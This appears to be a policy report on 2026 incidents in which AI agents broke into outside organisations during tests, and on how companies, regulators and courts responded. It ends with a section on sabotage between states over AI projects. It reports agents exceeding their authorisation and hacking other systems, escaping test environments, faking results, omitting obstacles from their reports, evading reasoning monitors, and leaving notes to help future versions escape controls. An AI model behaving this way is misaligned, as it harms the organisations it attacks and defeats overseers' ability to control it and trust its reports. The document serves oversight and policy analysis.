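At the end of September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, before the public had used it.

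Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could still be an improvement on the version that OpenAI withheld. But they give little reason to think that the delay solved the underlying problem.

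### OpenAI's new emergency procedures

OpenAI's most useful change may be how it handles uncertain alerts. AI monitors now read models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests, and OpenAI aims to have them notify staff of suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

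The company is also defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop or restart a system. It is building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not respond. These measures resemble the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents, and they fill part of the gap that Somani and colleagues found in companies' safety policies.

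If both 30-minute targets are met, the procedure takes an hour. On 11 July, agents took 86 minutes to go from preparing a file for the attack to extracting the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems. The procedure could have stopped them with 26 minutes to spare, but only if the monitor had detected the first step immediately. A faster AI system could finish before anyone decided how to respond, which is why OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdowns fully automatic in severe cases.

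OpenAI can afford false alarms in this setting. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, pausing it for an hour wastes $200,000 of computing time. That is a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size, and it harms nobody outside the company. OpenAI could accept many such pauses to prevent one attack like the one in July.

Missed alarms are a bigger worry. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring methods knowing about the attack, so detecting it was easier than detecting a new kind of misconduct would be. GPT-6.2 Astra was also able to evade monitors in some tests. And because the procedure relies on human judgement, staff could still dismiss a real alert if they decided that an agent's behaviour was normal for a hacking test.

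### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Like OpenAI, it mainly restricted research and testing.

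Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June was a response to the Commerce Department's export order, not to an incident of this kind.

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

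The list of known cases is probably incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Incident counts alone don't show which developer is safest, because a developer that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will appear worse.

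### Victims and suppliers

Firms outside the AI laboratories acted mainly to protect their own systems. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes. Modal, a cloud firm, confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform, although they had taken over one customer's application and used it to attack Hugging Face. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which was available by 27 July, a month before OpenAI published its full technical report.

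Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI after the attack. It joined a programme that gives defenders greater access to OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Some of this goodwill may have been practical, since Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to understand the attack and commercial models had refused to help with its first investigation.

Other organisations might not have known of an intrusion unless OpenAI told them. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Not all of them had suffered break-ins, but the problem extended well beyond Hugging Face. The organisations mentioned in California's lawsuit against OpenAI include the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites, according to Inc. Russia.

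OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened. California alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge.

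Late disclosure limits what other firms can do. A company that learns in October about an intrusion in June can change its passwords, but it can no longer stop the agent from copying its data. Suppliers and customers could act sooner if developers shared technical signs of an attack, such as the accounts that agents were using, before finishing their investigations.

### Commercial pressure and restraint

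In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, when they are most likely to take risks.

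Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer, even though it had removed the pledge. A narrow pause after a known failure is much easier to accept than a halt to development, because it costs less and has a clear end. The policy would matter more if repairs took a year and competitors kept training.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Admitting evaluators is the only one of the three steps that a company can take without agreement among competitors or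 governments.

OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives outside researchers access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that the participants are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. The programme should make problems harder to overlook, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop when one is found.

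The companies mostly paused research and future products. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. This choice was defensible because the version on sale had safeguards that the agents in the test lacked. Still, none of these pauses shows that a developer would give up existing revenue or disconnect customers who depended on a model.

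Competition remained strong in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. The people deciding whether the model was ready therefore had a great deal to lose from another delay, though the timing doesn't prove that investors influenced the release.

### Would catching an escape persuade a developer to stop?

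Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubted this two years before the attack. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagines a company that catches its AI system trying to escape. Some staff might take this as proof that the system has a dangerous goal. Others could call it a fluke, point out that models often behave strangely, and argue that stopping would only help competitors.

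Events since July partly contradict Shlegeris. OpenAI locked away the research model responsible for the attack, delayed its largest training run and later paused its most capable models after a much smaller incident. Its leaders did not dismiss the attack as a curiosity. But they resumed training within weeks, and development continued on models with similar or greater abilities. Shlegeris's doubt that a developer would abandon such systems still stands.

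The attack was easier to explain than a model patiently hiding a hostile goal would be. OpenAI could attribute the attack to cheating, impossible tasks and missing safeguards, all of which engineers can try to fix. Evidence of a hidden hostile goal would not point to such an obvious fix. It might justify a much longer halt, but it would probably also be more ambiguous, so colleagues could more easily disagree.

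Another difference is that Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident entirely private. The events of late May are closer to Shlegeris's scenario. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, no outside company had yet raised an alarm, and OpenAI continued training and testing its models.

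## The 2026 incidents: how governments and regulators responded

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over the next four months, state officials asked the company to stop some of its tests, investigated it and took it to court, while the White House relied on monitoring and voluntary commitments.

| Type of response | What happened | Date in 2026 | Time since OpenAI's disclosure |
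|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The White House's technology adviser received a briefing | Late July | A few days |
| Request | Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep evidence and stop certain tests | 3 August | 13 days |
| Diplomacy | The US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents | September | About two months |
| Court motion | Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models | 28 September | 69 days |
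| Voluntary agreement | Six technology executives signed a White House accord | 29 September | 70 days |
| Compulsory request for information | California served OpenAI with a subpoena | 30 September | 71 days |
| Lawsuit | California sued OpenAI | 16 November | 118 days |

Some of these delays look shorter when counted from a later disclosure. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected activity on US government websites, which belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Florida filed its motion three days after that disclosure, and California issued its subpoena five days after it. But Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and California had already announced an investigation.

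### Did any government order a model stopped?

On 12 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, a US Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic orally that someone had got past the safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that security staff use this ability every day to protect their systems, and that hardly anyone could release a new model if the government held every company to the same standard.

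Within hours, the government took offline a product that had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count. But it was concerned about people misusing the product, not about the AI seeking power.

After the July attack, the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop certain cyber tests, Florida asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside approval, and California asked a court to order changes in the company's practices. OpenAI was free to refuse the attorneys general's request and could contest the other two in court.

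A secret government order to stop another model is harder to rule out. Commerce sent its June order as a private letter, which became public because Anthropic announced it. A company that received a similar letter might prefer to blame the shutdown on a technical fault, especially in a country where officials discourage publicity.

### The White House and Congress

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Members of Congress introduced bills within days. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees and said the attack showed why government agencies should be involved in testing.

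Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Warner had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before releasing them. This might not have prevented the attack, which happened during the company's own tests of a model it never planned to release. To catch such a problem, the agency would need to observe internal testing, and Warner did call for government visibility throughout the process.

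On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord with Trump on "super intelligence", the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". CBS News describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", though KPBS notes that it is not binding. Trump considers self-policing the best balance between progress and safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, and he has opposed calls to slow AI development.

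A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public it has strong controls and a court finds that it does not, the company may have broken laws against misleading business practices. California makes this kind of argument against OpenAI. But a promise as vague as "robust internal controls" is hard to prove false, so the accord would be more useful if it specified, for example, how quickly staff must stop a test after an alarm.

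Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight to cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, has urged Democrats to call technology executives to hearings. The incoming leaders cannot yet do all they have promised, because they will not control the committees until the new Congress meets.

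House members from both parties have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its three chairs include Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to assess the causes quickly, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so it would depend on what companies chose to tell it. It could still help Congress avoid relying on press reports in the first days of a crisis.

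### The attorneys general

State attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm. They listed eleven categories of records for the company to preserve, including any notes that agents had left to help future versions of themselves escape OpenAI's controls. They also demanded that the company protect employees who reported dangers.

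At the end of their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to look for advanced ways to break into systems. The halt would last until the company showed that it could run such tests in a controlled and responsible way. The attorneys general described the risk as imminent, but the attack had ended three weeks earlier and OpenAI had stopped using the research model on 25 July. Their request concerned what later tests might cause, so it was closer to preventive than to preemptive action.

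A long halt might also have led companies to release models without knowing how dangerous they were, since developers run these tests to find that out. The attorneys general avoided part of this problem by asking for a halt only until the safeguards were good enough, but they did not say who would judge this or by what standard.

They had to rely on news reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, and they stated as fact that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Three weeks later METR, which had seen the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The mistake matters little for a request to preserve evidence, but it could matter a lot if officials were choosing between a brief pause and a permanent shutdown.

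Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had signed the letter, went further on 28 September. He filed a motion asking a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing AI models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The motion is part of a lawsuit he filed in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a fatal university shooting. Most of the motion's other demands concern children's use of ChatGPT and claims about the product's safety.

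Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Altman and others had said AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to cooperate on safety, and Uthmeier argued that OpenAI was asking the government to restrain it. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion also cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training and that policies should cover the whole industry.

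An order against one company would not solve the problem Altman described, because its competitors could continue. It might not even stop OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, because the Florida law behind the motion provides for injunctions that take effect "throughout the state". OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after Uthmeier filed the motion.

### California's lawsuit

California has a better claim to jurisdiction, since OpenAI is headquartered there. It also has more to lose economically. AI companies in the state raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the US total, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

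Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains his two claims, neither of which depends on a law written for AI.

The first claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the complaint, he says the company puts safeguards on the models it sells but "deliberately omits or removes" them during experiments and training (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

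Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a large number of people. The state argues that testing without proper safeguards could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. OpenAI could reply that somebody has to measure what models can do before criminals find out. That would be a good defence of testing in general, but it would not explain why agents in a dangerous test could reach the internet.

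Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable, and the warning signs OpenAI had in May and June support his claim. OpenAI's best answer may be that different teams had different warning signs and nobody put them together in time. A court could treat that as an honest mistake or as the kind of carelessness the law exists to prevent.

The complaint also covers later events, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI noticed within minutes, but no automatic control stopped the run, which continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If this is true, OpenAI had become faster at detecting incidents but not yet at responding to them. Its new emergency procedure aims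 to pause suspicious activity within an hour.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that agents allegedly gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys. Some allegedly reached employee records in other organisations' systems, containing names, birth dates and addresses. No court has tested these allegations or ruled on either claim.

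### What California wants from the court

Bonta is seeking repayment of money that people lost, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and an order to change OpenAI's practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

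The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court found 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack, they would total $88 million, which is less than 0.01% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement.

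An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than a fine. A judge might require outside approval before the company restarts a dangerous test, or an automatic shutdown when agents leave their permitted environment. Such an order would give California some of the control that the AI Kill Switch Act would give to federal officials, but only after the state won at trial or obtained an early injunction.

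OpenAI objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over an industry-wide problem. This is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. He may have sued OpenAI first because its case was more serious or better documented. OpenAI also points out that it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

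### Beyond the United States

Australia was one of the countries affected. California alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and Florida's motion mentions a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government in this position can secure its own website quickly, but it will find it harder to stop the agents because the company that runs them and most of the evidence are abroad.

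The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It could use them to demand information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was on sale. The Commission might find it harder to investigate the research model that carried out most of the attack, because the AI Act generally does not apply to a model before a company puts it on the market.

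The channel that the United States announced with China in September could help with a different danger, that China might mistake an attack by a private company's AI agents for one by the US government. OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents, even though both were American companies and willing to cooperate. If such agents had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those days suspecting the US government. The US could use the channel to tell China that the agents belonged to a private company that was shutting them down, which could prevent retaliation. This would work only if the company had told the US government in time and China believed the explanation.

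### Why did governments use so little force?

One possible explanation is that the attack did little visible harm. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be related to cyber tests. By contrast, California moved quickly in January when people were using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without their consent. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in the same week (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Some of the images showed child sexual abuse, so both the harm and the crime were obvious.

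The comparison supports the explanation that governments act once harm is visible, but clear law may also have influenced their responses, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The June export order is evidence against the visible-harm explanation, because the Commerce Department acted over possible misuse without waiting for harm.

Competition with China may explain why the White House opposed a general slowdown, but it can also lead the government to intervene. In June, Anthropic took its best models offline after the US government ordered it to limit foreign access to them. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies: "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles". Fear of a foreign rival can make a government more willing to intervene when it believes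 a model might help that rival, but less willing when the danger comes from the model itself.

A lack of legal power explains the states' behaviour better than it explains the federal government's. Florida and California wanted to change how OpenAI developed its models, but both had to adapt general consumer law and persuade a judge. Federal officials had no statute for stopping a dangerous model either, yet in June Commerce issued an order that covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce could have tried the same argument with OpenAI's research model if any foreign staff worked on it, though the same legal objections would have applied.

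Federal officials also had less reason to give an order because OpenAI had already acted. The company had stopped the test and the research model by the time the attorneys general wrote their letter, and had paused training for its most capable models by the time Uthmeier filed his motion. This may be the simplest reason for restraint, and it makes the 2026 incidents weak evidence of what governments would do if a developer refused to stop.

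Politics may also have played a part. According to LBC, Anthropic had fallen out with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government might have responded to the same weakness in a friendlier company's product with a phone call instead of an order. It has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the dispute mattered.

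### The incidents that OpenAI had not published

According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office. It had made only 27 of them public when he sued. KPBS notes that the total of more than 80 also exceeds the number outside researchers had found.

IBTimes UK stresses that the number does not mean 80 successful attacks, and an agent that briefly reached the internet may count the same as a group that broke into another company. Some cases may also have been waiting for review. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in September. The same company could therefore have a few dozen incidents or thousands, depending on the threshold. If a reporting law covered every purchase that an agent made without approval, it would also cover the furniture retailer's forty servers, and investigators might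 overlook the cases that mattered.

Bonta says he still does not know the full extent of the problem. He alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and that it discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively and will continue to.

### Do penalties discourage companies from reporting?

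The lawsuits give companies a reason to say less. Bonta drew on OpenAI's disclosures for his complaint, and Uthmeier used its leaders' public warnings. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that any candid incident report might become evidence.

Suppose an incident costs a company $10 million in penalties whenever it becomes known, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it if the company doesn't report it. Reporting it costs $10 million, but hiding it costs only $2 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $40 million for concealment, because a 20% chance of paying $50 million in total costs $10 million on average.

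If lawmakers doubled the penalty for the incident to $20 million, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $80 million. Punishing incidents more severely can therefore encourage secrecy unless the punishment for hiding them rises too. Better detection reduces the extra penalty needed. If the incident penalty stayed at $10 million and outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering the incident, an extra penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

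This calculation assumes that the company knows about the incident. OpenAI discovered two of its "critical" incidents only months after they happened, and a penalty for concealment cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed. A heavy penalty for the incident itself might encourage the company to prevent such cases, but might also discourage it from searching old records for them.

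The opposing argument is that voluntary reporting has already been tried and fell short, since it produced 27 incidents while a state investigation counted more than 80. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first announced the July attack. OpenAI began regular disclosures in September, when it was already under legal and political pressure, so it may have made even those reports partly because it could be forced to. On this view, promising leniency would reward companies for disclosures they should have made months earlier.

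Subpoenas have not fully worked either, if Bonta's account is right. He obtained a total but few of the details that other companies need to protect themselves. A law that specified what a report must contain and when it was due would leave less room for argument than a broad subpoena. Protections for employees would also make hidden incidents more likely to come out. Bonta has publicly invited anyone with information about the case to contact him.

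The rules could also set different penalties for different failures. A company that promptly reported an agent's first unauthorised connection might pay only the cost of repairs, while one that hid a break-in from its victims would face a large penalty. A developer that reported quickly should still compensate victims, such as an organisation whose employees' records its agent took.

Some proposals for the new Congress combine these powers. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for mandatory incident reports, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. In the example above, the threat of a halt would add to the $10 million a company loses by reporting. A company that expected to lose its main product after an honest report would report only if the penalty for silence were very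 large or the chance of discovery were high.

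## Sabotage and attack between states: a proposal and the nuclear record

American officials could subpoena OpenAI, sue it or call its chief executive, but a government has no such power over a company in another country. If it fears an AI project there, it can negotiate, withhold chips or other supplies, or try to damage the project.

A government might fear that a rival state's AI project will succeed and give the rival an overwhelming advantage, or that the developer will lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. Either fear could justify the same attack. To assess the first, the government needs to know how far ahead the rival is, but to assess the second, it needs to know how the system behaves, which is much harder to learn from abroad.

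### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would act on both fears. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that if a state aggressively seeks sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

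They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state holds back because it expects sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders might then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, the attacking state could openly disable data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks, and as a last resort destroy them with missiles.

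To keep such threats from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that, for the system to be stable, each side must see enough of the other's projects and be sufficiently able to sabotage them. Each state would therefore have to leave its own projects somewhat exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

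### How strongly would sabotage deter?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear deterrence works. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the expense of the strike. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. With a 90% chance of success, the strike is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Missile submarines, which are hard to find, keep the chance of success low and make an attack unattractive.

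In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides suffer the disaster. A state therefore gains little safety by holding back.

MAIM tries to solve this problem by stopping the leader before it wins. But the destruction of a project is a much milder punishment than the destruction of a country. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and the project costs 10. If s is the probability of successful sabotage, the expected gain from trying is 100(1 − s) − 10, so the state will try unless s is above 90%. If successful sabotage would also lead to fighting in which the state loses another 40, it will give up once s is above about 64%. Much of MAIM's deterrence therefore comes from the risk of escalation, which is also its most alarming feature.

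### Thresholds and visibility

In a nuclear standoff, everyone knows which act would bring retaliation. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such clear red line. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should agree on the limits in advance. They are especially concerned about AI systems that improve AI with little human help, because these could make progress very fast.

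Automating AI research is a gradual process, however, and it may have begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that its early stages are already visible in the crucial role of AI coding agents. A government might therefore object when AI systems do half of a rival's research, while the rival expects no objection until they do nearly all of it, and neither could easily measure the share.

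MAIM also assumes that rivals can detect and interrupt AI development before it produces smarter-than-human systems, as *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't see each other's projects well enough. A satellite can show a new data centre and its cooling equipment, but it can't show that researchers inside have discovered a much better algorithm. Spies could detect some of what satellites miss, and inspectors could detect more if governments let them in.

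A developer can also spread its training across several sites, which makes physical attack harder. But a cyberattack that corrupts the shared software could delay all the sites at once without destroying any of them. The delay might be short if the developer has clean saved copies, so the attacker would need to be able to repeat the attack.

### Would states take the risk?

Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep less violent options available. But a weakness that lets a foreign government disrupt a training run might also let criminals steal the model weights.

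In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they want to make those threats less likely to cause war. Their reply is persuasive only if this prediction is right. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) gives MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's military effects.

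Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not work, and the leading AI powers, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the two going to war over an activity that appears harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that a rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves could make leaders willing to take such a risk again. Rendall and his co-authors also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

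The leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers measures that would make a promise of restraint more credible, including diplomacy, AI model specifications that include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents models from having certain abilities. These measures would address the commitment problem directly, but a rival would need to check that the leading state had not secretly trained another model without the restrictions.

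### When states attacked nuclear programmes

No government has publicly admitted attacking another state's AI project, so the best historical comparison is with nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. In its statistical analysis, the main factors that made such cases more likely were a history of violent conflict between the states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

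The study found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevented attacks. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study, reports that another team obtained the same estimate from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but the list of cases may still be incomplete because governments often keep rejected war plans secret. The missing cases may be those in which fear of retaliation prevented an attack.

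In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most occurred during wars or other continuing conflicts. In the Second World War, Allied forces repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists needed for their reactor research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Only two were sudden raids outside a wider conflict, both by Israel.

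Leaders also considered many attacks that they did not carry out:

| States | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Early 1960s | President Kennedy considered force, including saboteurs from Taiwan; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union and South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked Washington to help attack a nuclear plant, but Washington did not agree |
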